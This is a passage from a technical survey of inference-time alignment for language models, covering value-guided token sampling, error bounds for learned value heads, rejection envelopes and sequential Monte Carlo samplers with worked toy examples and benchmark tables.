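Training can instead push V̂ at each prefix toward the average of V̂ over the possible next tokens, as in the recursion for V*, and use the actual weight only at the end of the response. This method can train on responses the base model didn't write, but its targets move as V̂ changes. Zhu and Lu point out that it controls the error of each step, while regression on final weights controls the error over the rest of the response.

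### Regression on the reward

Early methods used a simpler training target. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) estimates from a prefix the probability that the finished text will have a desired attribute, then multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by that estimate. If the weight is 1 for text with the attribute and 0 otherwise, this probability is the prefix value, so a perfect predictor gives exact samples.

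*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to real-valued rewards. Its value head learns the expected reward of the continuations, E[r | prefix], and the sampler multiplies each next-token probability by exp(E[r | prefix]/β). V* instead averages exp(r/β) over the continuations, so by Jensen's inequality β log V* is at least E[r | prefix]. If the rewards of the continuations are normal with variance σ², the gap is σ²/(2β), so regression on r undervalues prefixes whose rewards vary widely. In the toy case, this method gives token A a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.44.

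Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for a different objective from J. At each position, the rule maximizes the expected final reward if the unmodified base model generates the rest, minus a KL penalty on the next token alone.

The difference can reverse which branch a sampler favors. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the right branch gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so regression on r favors the left, but at β = 0.1 the prefix values are 2.7 and 1,102. If the base model picks each branch half the time, π* goes right 99.8% of the time, while the sampler based on expected rewards goes left 62% of the time. In the limit as β falls to zero, that sampler always goes left and gets 0.1, while π* always gets a reward of 1.

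Zhou and colleagues also claim that in this limit the KL divergence of π* from the base model is log(1/p), where p is the base probability of the right branch. This formula omits the second choice, which adds log 20 ≈ 3.0 to the divergence.

Mudgal and colleagues also used their value head to select whole blocks of tokens. The sampler draws several blocks, keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there. It reached the same reward as best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. But always keeping the best block does not sample from π*, and it does not reliably maximize reward, even with exact values. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where a first bit of 1 guarantees a tiny reward, while 0 leads to a full reward on rare continuations. The average reward is higher after 1, so a search that keeps only the highest-valued prefixes discards every path to the full reward,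 unless it keeps exponentially many prefixes. If the reward itself is the weight, sampling from π* yields at least a third of the full reward on average.

### Learning the distribution of rewards

The method of Zhou and colleagues, Q♯, learns the whole distribution of rewards that the base model obtains from a prefix. For general rewards, the network predicts a histogram. For yes/no rewards, it predicts the success probability p, and the prefix value follows as

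V* = 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1)

The network never has to fit the enormous weights, and one trained network serves every β.

Q♯ also generates the first part of each training response with the current guided sampler and the rest with the base model, since a head trained only on base-model responses may be inaccurate on the prefixes that guidance leads to. The recorded reward is still a sample from the right distribution, because that distribution depends only on how the base model continues the prefix.

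Zhou and colleagues guided 8-billion-parameter Llama models with a 1-billion-parameter value model. The table compares Q♯ with guidance by expected reward, with accuracies in percent.

| Base model and task | Base accuracy | Expected reward | Q♯ | KL, expected reward | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
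| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The gains in accuracy over the older rule are small, but the KL divergence from the base model falls by half or more. The formulas suggest this is because the older rule, which uses expected reward, favors better tokens too strongly when success is already likely. For example, if two candidate tokens lead to success with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, then at β = 0.1 the exact rule multiplies the odds of the better token by 1.8, while the expected-reward rule multiplies them by 54.6. When success is rare, the expected-reward rule favors the better token too weakly. With probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, it multiplies the odds by 1.5, while the exact rule multiplies them by 5.0.

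In a separate test on validation problems, replacing the distributional loss with squared error lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 81.4% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 65.4% on MATH. The convergence guarantee for Q♯ assumes that the network can represent the true reward distributions. Its constants include the ratio of the largest possible weight to the prefix value. This ratio is 22,026 at β = 0.1 for a prefix with no chance of success.

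*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still uses expected reward as a guide, defining a token's value as the expected future reward after it and re-ranking candidates by that value.

### Guidance token by token

Given a value head, the sampler draws each token from

q(y_h | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}) = π_ref(y_h | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}) × V̂(x, y₁, …, y_h) / N(x, y₁, …, y_{h−1})

Here N is the average of V̂ over all possible next tokens, weighted by their base-model probabilities. This sum over the vocabulary is feasible to compute, but a head that scores one candidate at a time must run once for every token in the vocabulary. A head that outputs values for the whole vocabulary at once takes less compute, but Zhou and colleagues found it about one percentage point less accurate.

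Multiplying these probabilities over a whole response and regrouping the factors gives

q(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × [V̂(x, y)/N(x)] × ∏_{h=1}^{H−1} [V̂(x, y₁, …, y_h) / N(x, y₁, …, y_h)]

If V̂ = V*, every prefix value equals the average over its extensions, so each factor in the product is 1. Then N(x) = Z(x) and q = π*. With an imperfect head, each intermediate prefix contributes a factor that can differ from 1, and these factors multiply.

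Suppose V̂ is always within a factor of 1 + ε of V*. Rohatgi and colleagues bound the total variation distance from π* by H√(2 log(1 + ε)). For H = 100 tokens and ε = 0.01, this bound is 14, far above the maximum possible distance of 1. A sharper bound follows from the log-ratio between the guided and exact next-token probabilities, which is at most 2 log(1 + ε) in absolute value. The KL divergence at each token is therefore at most 2 log²(1 + ε). Summing over the H tokens gives a total KL divergence of at most 2H log²(1 + ε), so the total variation distance is at most √H log(1 + ε), or 0.10 in the same case.

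### A small error on every token

The first counterexample of Rohatgi and colleagues shows that growth with √H can occur. The base model writes a, b or c with equal probability at each of H positions. The weight is 1 if the response contains no c and 0 otherwise, so π* is uniform over strings of a and b. After h tokens without a c, the exact prefix value is (2/3)^(H−h). The value head returns 1 + ε times the exact value for prefixes that end in a, and the exact value for all others.

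The guided sampler never writes c, but it writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. The expected number of a's is therefore too high by about εH/4. Under π* that number has a standard deviation of √H/2, so the shift is about ε√H/2 standard deviations. The total variation distance grows at the same rate until it approaches 1.

| Tokens | Distance, ε = 0.01 | Distance, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
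| 100 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Every output satisfies the constraint, so a success rate would not reveal the problem. The distances would be the same if the head overestimated a at some positions and b at others, because swapping the two letters at any position leaves π* unchanged.

Large errors can make parts of the target nearly unreachable. At ε = 1 and H = 100, the sampler gives each string with at most 50 a's less than 0.3% of its correct probability, and these strings together have more than half of the probability under π*.

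### A value that arrives one step late

The second counterexample uses the earlier model that writes H random bits, with each 1 multiplying the weight by e. Under π*, each bit is 1 with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. The value head reports the exact value of the prefix without its last bit:

V̂(y₁, …, y_h) = V*(y₁, …, y_{h−1})

This estimate is always within a factor of two of the true value. But V̂ is the same whether the new bit is 0 or 1, so it cancels when the sampler renormalizes. Both bits keep probability 1/2, and the sampler just samples from the base model. With β = 1/H, which puts the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the regret on J is log((1 + e)/2) − 1/2 ≈ 0.12 for every H. For 100 bits, the total variation distance from π* is about 0.98.

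The information about each bit appears in the value one step late, after the sampler has committed to the bit, and it affects all the next candidates equally. A sampler that can delete tokens could still use this information, which is the idea behind the backtracking method of Rohatgi and colleagues.

Late information can also arise in training. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the value at many positions depends on whether a count of earlier bits is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Other positions reveal the answer directly. The backtracking sampler found correct responses to this task faster than token-by-token guidance did, and its advantage grew with length.

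Extra computation can't fix the sampler's error in either counterexample if the sampler follows a single path and never corrects it. Zhu and Lu prove that such a sampler can reach arbitrarily high accuracy only if the value model is perfect.

### Consistent value functions

A value head avoids this accumulation if V̂ at every prefix equals the average of V̂ over its one-token extensions. Each factor in the product above is then 1, as it is for V*, and the output is

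q(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) V̂(x, y) / N(x)

Such a head is the exact value function for a different weight, which is its own estimate for the finished response. The sampler draws exactly from the distribution tilted by that weight, so errors on intermediate prefixes have no separate effect. If V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V*, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the total variation distance by √(2 log(1 + ε)), regardless of length. The sharper argument above gives a bound of log(1 + ε), which is 0.095 for ε = 0.1.

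The head in the first counterexample is inconsistent. After any prefix without a c, the average of V̂ over extensions is (1 + ε/2) times the exact value, whether the prefix ends in a or b. But V̂ itself is too high only when the prefix ends in a.

Ordinary regression doesn't enforce consistency. One way to guarantee it is to train a second language model π̃ and define the value through the ratio of the two models:

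V̂(x, y₁, …, y_h) = V̂(x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}) × π̃(y_h | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}) / π_ref(y_h | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1})

Guidance with this V̂ samples from π̃. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this explains earlier reports that implicit value functions work better for token-level guidance than explicit ones, though they may be harder to learn.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because ε must now bound the error on whole responses. The biased sampler from the first counterexample is itself a language model, so it also defines a consistent value function. With ε = 0.1 and 100 tokens, that function overestimates the value of the all-a string by a factor of about 105. Small errors in π̃'s next-token probabilities can accumulate in the same way during training.

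### Error measures that are not enough

Both counterexamples assume that V̂ is close to V* at every prefix. Regression guarantees only a small average error on base-model responses. Rohatgi and colleagues show that three natural average or additive error measures are too weak for any efficient algorithm, including ones that backtrack.

A small additive error in a value head does not guarantee useful guidance, because most prefix values are tiny. Suppose the base model writes 40 random bits, and one secret string has weight 1 while all others have weight 0. A head that outputs 0 for the first 20 bits and the exact value afterwards has an error of at most one in a million. But a sampler using it gets no guidance until it has guessed the first 20 bits, which takes around half a million attempts on average.

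A value head's relative error, averaged over prefixes from the base model, can be small even when the head is inaccurate on prefixes that are likely under π*. In another example with 40 bits, nearly all the weight is on strings that start with 20 zeros, and strings that end in a secret 20-bit sequence account for half of π*. The head is exact for the first 20 bits but has no information about the secret sequence. Its average relative error is still below one in a million, because the base model almost never starts with 20 zeros.

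The third measure is the mean squared error of β log V̂. This error can be of order β under both the base model and π* even when the head contains no information about a string that holds at least a quarter of π*'s probability. The base model rarely enters the affected region, and π* enters it often but almost always follows the one path on which the head is correct. The proof covers only samplers that cannot score finished responses. Rohatgi and colleagues expect, but do not prove, a similar obstacle for samplers that can.

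If V̂/V* and V*/V̂ both average at most 1 + ε over prefixes drawn from π*, the backtracking sampler gives most responses from π* a reasonable share of their correct probability. Token-by-token guidance has no such guarantee, because it fails on the first counterexample, which meets this condition. An additive error of at most εZ(x) at every prefix is also sufficient if we add εZ(x) to every estimate, but this requires knowing the normalizing constant Z(x).

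### Learned envelopes for rejection sampling

Even an accurate value head can require a lot of compute when each step has too many possible outcomes to list, as when a step is a whole sentence. Rejection sampling avoids listing them by accepting each proposed step with probability V̂(new state)/M, where M is an upper bound on V̂. A single M for all states must be at least as large as the highest V̂ of any state. From an ordinary state, most proposed steps lead to values far below M, so the sampler rejects nearly all of them.

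Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, learn a bound that depends on the current state s:

M(s) = exp(b(s) + τ)

The function b(s) predicts log V̂ for the next state, and the margin τ makes the bound hold most of the time. The user chooses δ, the allowed probability that a proposal exceeds the bound. The sampler accepts such a proposal with probability 1, but exact sampling would require an acceptance probability above 1, so these proposals are sampled too rarely.

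The Chernoff bound determines the margin. For any λ > 0, the probability that log V̂ − b exceeds τ is at most exp(−λτ) E[exp(λ(log V̂ − b))]. Setting this expression equal to δ gives

τ = (1/λ) [log(1/δ) + log E[exp(λ(log V̂ − b))]]

Training sets b and λ to minimize a bound on the sampling error, one step at a time, using states that the sampler reaches.

The guarantee limits how far the output distribution can be from exact guidance with the same V̂. If log V̂ is normally distributed across proposals with standard deviation σ, each step adds at most about 2δ exp(2σ√(2 log(1/δ))) to the total variation distance, ignoring estimation error and a factor that is near 1 when proposals rarely exceed the bound in any state. For δ = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.004 per step, with at most about two proposals per step on average. For σ = 0.5, it is 0.08 per step, so the sum reaches 1, the largest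 possible distance, after about a dozen steps.

The distance from exact guidance to π* depends on the value head. Madhow and colleagues bound it by (e^(2B)/2) times the square root of the mean squared errors of log V̂ summed over the steps, where B is the largest absolute reward divided by β. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 240 million. An exponential factor is expected because averaging errors under the base model can miss errors on the important prefixes. The learned envelope reduces the computation that guidance needs but does not correct V̂.

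Madhow and colleagues tested the method on diffusion models, which refine a whole output over many steps. The first test used a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions with a reward region that the base model reaches about once in 1,000 samples. The learned envelope used 5.5 times the computation of one unguided sample, compared with 69 times for plain rejection with the same value estimates. Best-of-n needed about seven times as many model queries as the envelope to reach similar alignment. Both rejection methods still did not match π* because of errors in V̂.

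The second test used LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a three-sentence story with sentences beginning with A, B and C, and each correct letter earned a third of the reward. Query counts are relative to unguided sampling.

| Method | Average reward | Model queries |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Plain rejection, β = 0.3 | 0.863 | 1.98 |
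| Learned envelope, β = 0.3 | 0.885 | 1.21 |
| Plain rejection, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned envelope, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |

At β = 0.1, the envelope cut queries by 87% relative to plain rejection with almost no change in reward. It reached a similar reward to best-of-2 with 20% to 40% fewer queries. These counts exclude training the value model and the envelope, which is worthwhile only when drawing many samples. The theory also covers autoregressive models, but Madhow and colleagues did not test any.

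## Sequential Monte Carlo

Token-by-token guidance builds a single response, so it cannot undo the value head's errors. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends several partial responses, called particles, in parallel and uses V̂ to decide which to keep. Statisticians developed the method in the 1990s under the name particle filtering, and engineers have used it for tasks such as tracking a robot's position.

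### The algorithm

SMC starts with N empty responses and repeats three steps until all of them are complete.

1. Extend each particle by a token, or a block of tokens, sampled from the base model.
2. Give the particle the weight V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix).
3. Resample: draw N particles with replacement, each with probability proportional to its weight.

For a finished response, V̂ is the actual weight exp(r/β). After the last extension, the sampler returns one particle, chosen with probability proportional to its weight.

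The toy case at β = 1 shows one round with four particles. Responses 1 and 4 begin with token A, and responses 2 and 3 with token B. Suppose a rough value head assigns 2 to A, 4 to B, and 1 to the empty prefix (the exact values for A and B are 2.74 and 4.28).

| Particle | First token | Weight | Copies after resampling | Completed as | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 1 | Response 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
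| 2 | A | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| 3 | B | 4 | 2 | Responses 2 and 3 | 2.72/4 = 0.68 and 7.39/4 = 1.85 |
| 4 | A | 2 | 1 | Response 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The first weights sum to 10, so each of the four draws picks particle 3 with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. In this run, particle 3 gets two copies and particle 2 disappears. The sampler then returns response 3 with probability 1.85/3.53 ≈ 0.52, response 1 with probability 0.28 and response 2 with probability 0.19.

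### An unbiased estimate of Z

SMC also estimates the normalizing constant Z, by multiplying V̂ of the empty prefix by the average weight at each step. In this run the average weights are 2.5 and 0.88, so the estimate Ẑ is 2.20, while Z is 3.43. A single run can be far off, but the expected value of Ẑ is exactly Z for any number of particles. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this by induction over the steps.

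The toy case shows why errors in the value head do not change this average. A copy of prefix A has an expected second weight of V*(A)/V̂(A), or 2.74/2. Resampling picks each prefix with probability proportional to V̂, which cancels the V̂ in the denominator. Given the first tokens A, A, B and A, the expected second average is therefore the sum of the exact values divided by the sum of the estimates, 12.48/10. Multiplying by the first average of 2.5 gives 3.12, the mean exact value of the four tokens. Averaged over all possible draws of the first tokens, this mean equals Z.

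The same cancellation happens along each particle. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) notes that without resampling, the weights from each step multiply to the final weight, whatever the intermediate values were. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) therefore treats these values as a design choice, set by hand or learned, that affects the variance of the weights but not the target. The only restriction is that V̂ must not be zero for a prefix that can still lead to a response with positive weight, because the sampler would permanently discard that prefix.

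These weights let SMC correct errors that token-by-token guidance makes. If V̂ is too high at one position, the next weight divides by the same inflated number, which corrects for the overestimate. SMC can also use information that arrives late. In the earlier example, the value head's output reflected each random bit one step late, so guidance sampled from the base model. In SMC, a particle gets a weight of 1.46 if its previous bit was 1 and 0.54 if it was 0, so resampling favors particles with a 1.

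Some samplers for mathematical reasoning lack this property. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes a particle filter that multiplies a particle's weight at each step by the process reward model's score, without dividing by the previous score. A solution with scores of 0.9 and 0.9 then gets three times the weight of one with scores of 0.3 and 0.9, even though their final scores are equal. If the scores estimate the prefix value V*, the sampler counts the value of earlier prefixes repeatedly and no longer targets π*.

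### Why a single output is still biased

An unbiased Ẑ does not make the returned response an exact sample from π*. Golowich and colleagues prove that, averaged over runs, Ẑ times the probability of returning y equals Z π*(y | x). Runs with a large Ẑ should therefore get more weight, but a user who runs the sampler once and takes its output weights every run equally.

SMC with one particle returns an ordinary base-model response, so response 4 of the toy case appears in 5% of runs. Those runs have Ẑ = 20.09, which is 5.86 times the average. Weighting the runs by Ẑ would raise the share of response 4 from 5% to the correct 29%.

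More particles make Ẑ vary less from run to run, so ignoring this variation causes less error. Golowich and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the sampler's output distribution and π* by E|Ẑ − Z|/(2Z). If Ẑ differs from Z by 10% on average, the distance is at most 0.05.

A developer can also remove the bias by rejection, which means accepting a whole run with probability proportional to its Ẑ and starting again otherwise. Suppose V̂ is within a factor C_∞ of V* at every prefix, and let C_act be the token-level coverage. Golowich and colleagues prove that getting within distance δ of the target distribution then takes on the order of H C_∞⁴ C_act² log(C_∞H/δ) particles and C_∞² log(1/δ) runs. Both grow only logarithmically in 1/δ, whereas the number of particles in their bound for plain SMC is proportional to 1/δ².

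### Loss of diversity and effective sample size

Resampling duplicates some particles and drops others, and the copies of a particle share its history. Even with equal weights, each round drops about 37% of a large set of particles. After roughly 2N rounds, all N particles usually descend from a single ancestor. Ten particles resampled at every token of a long response therefore end up differing only in the last twenty tokens or so. With unequal weights, the particles reach a single common ancestor in fewer rounds.

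The usual remedy is to resample only when the weights have become too uneven. The standard measure is the effective sample size:

N_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. For the first weights in the toy run it is 100/28 ≈ 3.6 out of 4, so most implementations would skip that resampling step and let the particles keep their accumulated weights. After a resampling step, each particle gets the average weight. Xefteri and colleagues explain that this keeps Ẑ unbiased.

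The effective sample size does not measure how different the particles are. Right after resampling it equals N, even if every particle is a copy of the same prefix.

Particles can lose diversity too early in reasoning tasks, where a process reward model may score an early step too highly. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) proposes a variant that adds one step to keep the particles diverse and another to counter short-sighted updates. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling* instead mixes the base model's next-token predictions with those of a version guided by a hint, to steer particles away from wrong early assumptions.

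### How many particles are enough

Golowich and colleagues give a bound with two conditions. The token-level coverage must be at most C_act, and for every length h the χ² divergence from the prefixes of π* to the prefixes that V̂ favors must be at most C_χ². More precisely, the second distribution is the base model's distribution over h-token prefixes, tilted by V̂. SMC with N particles is then within

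√(H² C_act (C_χ² + 1)/N)

of π* in total variation distance.

The proof tracks the running estimate of Z multiplied by the particles' weighted average of V*/V̂. This product starts at Z and ends at Ẑ, and its expected change at each step is zero. Because the N particles are independent given the previous step, each change has relative size at most √(C_act(C_χ² + 1)/N). Summing the changes over H steps bounds the average error of Ẑ and therefore the bias of the output.

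The χ² condition concerns averages only:

1 + χ² = E_π*[V̂/V*] × E_π*[V*/V̂]

Large errors on prefixes that have almost no probability under π* can therefore be harmless. In the earlier example, where the head overestimates the value of every prefix ending in a, χ² is only 0.125 and C_act is 1.5 when the estimate is twice the true value. The error of SMC in this example goes to zero as N grows, unlike that of token-by-token guidance. The backtracking sampler of Rohatgi and colleagues has a weaker guarantee, which requires much the same average condition.

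If V̂ is sometimes far too low, χ² can be infinite. Golowich and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for this case, which replaces C_χ² + 1 with a chosen cutoff M and adds a term for the probability, under π*, of prefixes whose value V̂ underestimates by more than a factor of M. For a fixed M, adding particles does not reduce that term.

### A perfect value function is not enough

The bound grows with H even if V̂ = V*, in which case guidance with a single particle would be exact. Golowich and colleagues use a coin-flip example to show that this growth partly reflects a real weakness of SMC. In the example, the base model writes H random bits and each 1 doubles the final weight, so each bit is 1 with probability 2/3 under π*.

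Take two particles with exact values. Half the time they draw the same bit, their weights are equal, and that bit is as likely to be 0 as 1. The other half of the time they draw different bits, and resampling picks the 1 with probability 2/3. The output bit is therefore 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12 ≈ 0.58 instead of 0.67. The bias comes from normalizing the weights, which makes a particle's chance of survival depend on what the other particles drew. For N particles the shortfall is about 0.15/N on every bit. The number of ones in a response then deviates from its correct distribution in proportion to √H/N, which gives these total variation distances:

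| Tokens | 10 particles | 100 particles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

An accurate sample therefore needs on the order of √H particles. For 1,000 tokens and a distance of 0.1, the upper bound is 133 million particles, but about 40 are enough in this example. Golowich and colleagues leave the correct dependence on H as an open problem.

Their variant with rejection avoids the interference. It picks a current particle at random, extends it with the base model, and accepts the result with probability V̂(new)/(η V̂(old)), where η is at least the largest possible value of V̂(new)/V̂(old). It repeats this until it has N accepted particles for the next set. In the coin-flip example, each accepted bit is 1 with probability exactly 2/3, whatever the other particles contain. If every χ² divergence is at most ε², the distance from π* is at most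 εH/√N, so a perfect value function gives exact samples with a single particle. The expected number of extensions is on the order of NHη.

The number of particles must grow with length for any method that chooses them without using values from later positions. Golowich and colleagues construct problems in which C_act is 2 and V̂ is always within a factor of e³ ≈ 20 of V*. If such a method uses at most log H/(4 log log H) particles and H is sufficiently large, then for at least one of these problems, some set of responses has probability at least 1/2 under π*, but the method produces a response from that set with probability below H^(−1/5). This rules out using a fixed number of particles for all lengths, but it matters little in practice because the bound is only about one particle for H = 10,000.

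Lookahead is one way to avoid the lower bound. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) samples short continuations of each particle and scores their quality to decide how many copies the particle gets. It proves that this reduces variance, and therefore the number of particles needed, if the score rises in proportion to the true future value. Sampling the continuations takes additional computation, so using fewer particles may not reduce the total.

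### Consistency from one step to the next

Zhu and Lu published an earlier analysis with a different measure of error. They compare V̂ at each prefix with the average of V̂ over its extensions by one step, where a step may be a token or a whole sentence. Their error ε is the smallest number for which the two are always within a factor of 1 + ε. They also assume that a single step changes V̂ by at most a factor of L, up or down. For T steps and a total variation distance of δ, it is then enough to have

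N ≥ L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

If ε is at most 1/T, the exponential factor stays below e⁶ ≈ 403, and the total computation is on the order of L⁶T²/δ, which is polynomial in the length. With a fixed error of 1%, the factor is about 370 for 100 steps and 8 × 10²⁵ for 1,000.

Zhu and Lu prove that any sampler that can only draw continuations from the base model and query V̂ needs computation on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) in the worst case. For a 1% error and 1,000 steps, this is about 760. In both the upper and lower bounds, exponential growth stops when the error is of order 1/T, although the exponents differ by a factor of nine. Token-by-token guidance has a similar threshold, since its distance from π* is at most 2Tε, a bound that is informative only for ε below 1/(2T).

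Golowich and colleagues compare V̂ with V* and average the error over prefixes drawn from π*, while Zhu and Lu compare V̂ with its own values at the next step and require the error to be small at every prefix. When ε is of order 1/T and L is bounded, the one-step errors compound to at most a constant factor, so the conditions of Golowich and colleagues also hold.

C_χ² can be small even when ε is large. In the example with the doubled values, ε is at least 0.5 at every length, so Zhu and Lu's formula grows exponentially, while C_χ² stays at 0.125. Hard constraints are also a problem for their theorem, because a single forbidden token sends V̂ to zero and makes L infinite. Their stricter assumptions do let N grow with 1/δ instead of 1/δ². For the coin-flip example with 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.1, their formula gives 57,000 particles, which is still far more than needed but much closer to the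 required number than 133 million.

Zhu and Lu's measure is also easier to check. A developer can compute the one-step error at any prefix by scoring all possible next tokens, whereas computing C_χ² requires V*, which is unknown.

### Hand-built weights for code and molecules

A sampler can compute its intermediate weights with programs instead of learning them. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) uses programs that check partial outputs in four domains. A grammar, which takes little compute to check for every possible next token, masks forbidden tokens as the particles grow. A check that takes more compute runs only on the particles themselves and adjusts their weights.

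| Domain | Base model | Grammar | Expensive check on partial output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a planning goal | Llama 3.1 8B | Planning language | Simulate a known plan and compare the result with the stated goal |
| Molecules | Llama 3.1 8B | Chemical notation | Test whether the partial molecule is valid |
| Python for data science | Llama 3 70B | None | Run the finished lines on a test case and look for errors |
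| Text-to-SQL | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | SQL | Test whether the columns belong to the queried tables |

The weights also correct the bias from renormalizing after each mask. At every step, SMC multiplies each particle's weight by the share of the base model's probability that falls on tokens the mask allows. The sampler resamples when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as N/3. For Python, it resamples after whole lines instead of tokens, so that it compares programs at similar stages.

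The table shows average scores with ten particles. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure how drug-like the molecule is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask only | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask, corrected weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, corrected weights, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
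| All checks, no resampling | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| All checks and resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

With all checks in place, resampling added 0.16 for goals, 0.17 for molecules and 0.06 for Python, but nothing measurable for SQL. For goals, resampling with the grammar alone achieved nearly the full score, while for molecules it helped only when combined with the validity check. In three domains, SMC matched or beat importance sampling that used ten times as many particles. The expensive checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Some of these checks use information that many applications lack, such as a known plan or a test case.

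Loula and colleagues attribute the gains to a better approximation of the target distribution. They estimated log Z − KL(q ‖ π*) for each method's output distribution q, on one representative problem per domain. Correcting the weights improved this measure in all four domains. Resampling improved it for goals and Python but had no significant effect on it for molecules, the domain where resampling raised the score most. The link between accurate sampling and good scores is therefore plausible but not consistent.

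### Reward-guided decoding with lookahead

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied SMC to mathematics, code and science questions without training a value head. The sampler first sharpens the base model by raising its next-token probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing. It then extends 16 particles in blocks of 64 tokens for code or 512 for the other tasks, and multiplies each particle's weight by a reward for the text so far. The target is the sharpened model times a product of rewards over prefixes, which differs from π*.

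After resampling, the sampler tries to improve copies with a low reward. For each one, it proposes a new last block and samples two continuations of the old version and two of the new one. It then uses their estimated future rewards to decide whether to accept the change. This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard Markov chain technique. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | SMC, no lookahead | Full method |
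|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 41.5 | 42.7 | 62.8 | 78.1 |

(The abstract gives 78.4% instead of 79.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.) On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the full method scored 3.6 to 6.1 points higher than SMC without lookahead. But for DeepSeek-Math-7B, sampling at a low temperature scored 43.0%, slightly higher than the full method's 42.4%.

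A lower temperature alone accounts for 13 of the 29 points gained over the base model for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. The full method also adds both the lookahead and the rewriting of weak copies, so their separate effects can't be determined from the table. The HumanEval reward and the benchmark's grading both use unit tests, so those results may not carry over to problems without tests. Best-of-n scored 60.9% on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, but the comparison is uneven because it ranked candidates by their probability under the model, not by the reward.

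More computation seems to help the full method in particular. On 82 HumanEval problems, SMC without lookahead stopped improving at about 73%, while the full method reached 94% with roughly 144,000 tokens per problem.

The convergence theorems do not cover this sampler. Its weights and its acceptance rule target different distributions. The acceptance rule's target applies the fourth power to the probability of the whole response, without renormalizing at each token. The sampler also rewrites only copies with a low reward, and the acceptance rule does not correct for this selection. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report strong benchmark scores, but the distribution of the outputs is unknown, even in the limit of many particles.

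## Learned twist functions and twisted proposals

The SMC samplers described so far mostly draw tokens from the base model and use V̂ only to decide which particles survive. V̂ can also steer the choice of tokens. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, separate the two decisions. The intermediate targets determine which partial responses survive, and the proposal q determines which tokens the sampler tries. After a new token y_h, a particle's weight is

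w = [π_ref(y_h | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}) / q(y_h | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1})] × V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix)

If the base model is the proposal, the first factor is 1, which leaves the weights of the previous section.

### Targets for partial responses

Zhao and colleagues call V̂ a twist function. At each length h it defines a twisted target, a distribution over prefixes:

π_h(y₁, …, y_h | x) = π_ref(y₁, …, y_h | x) × V̂(x, y₁, …, y_h) / Z_h

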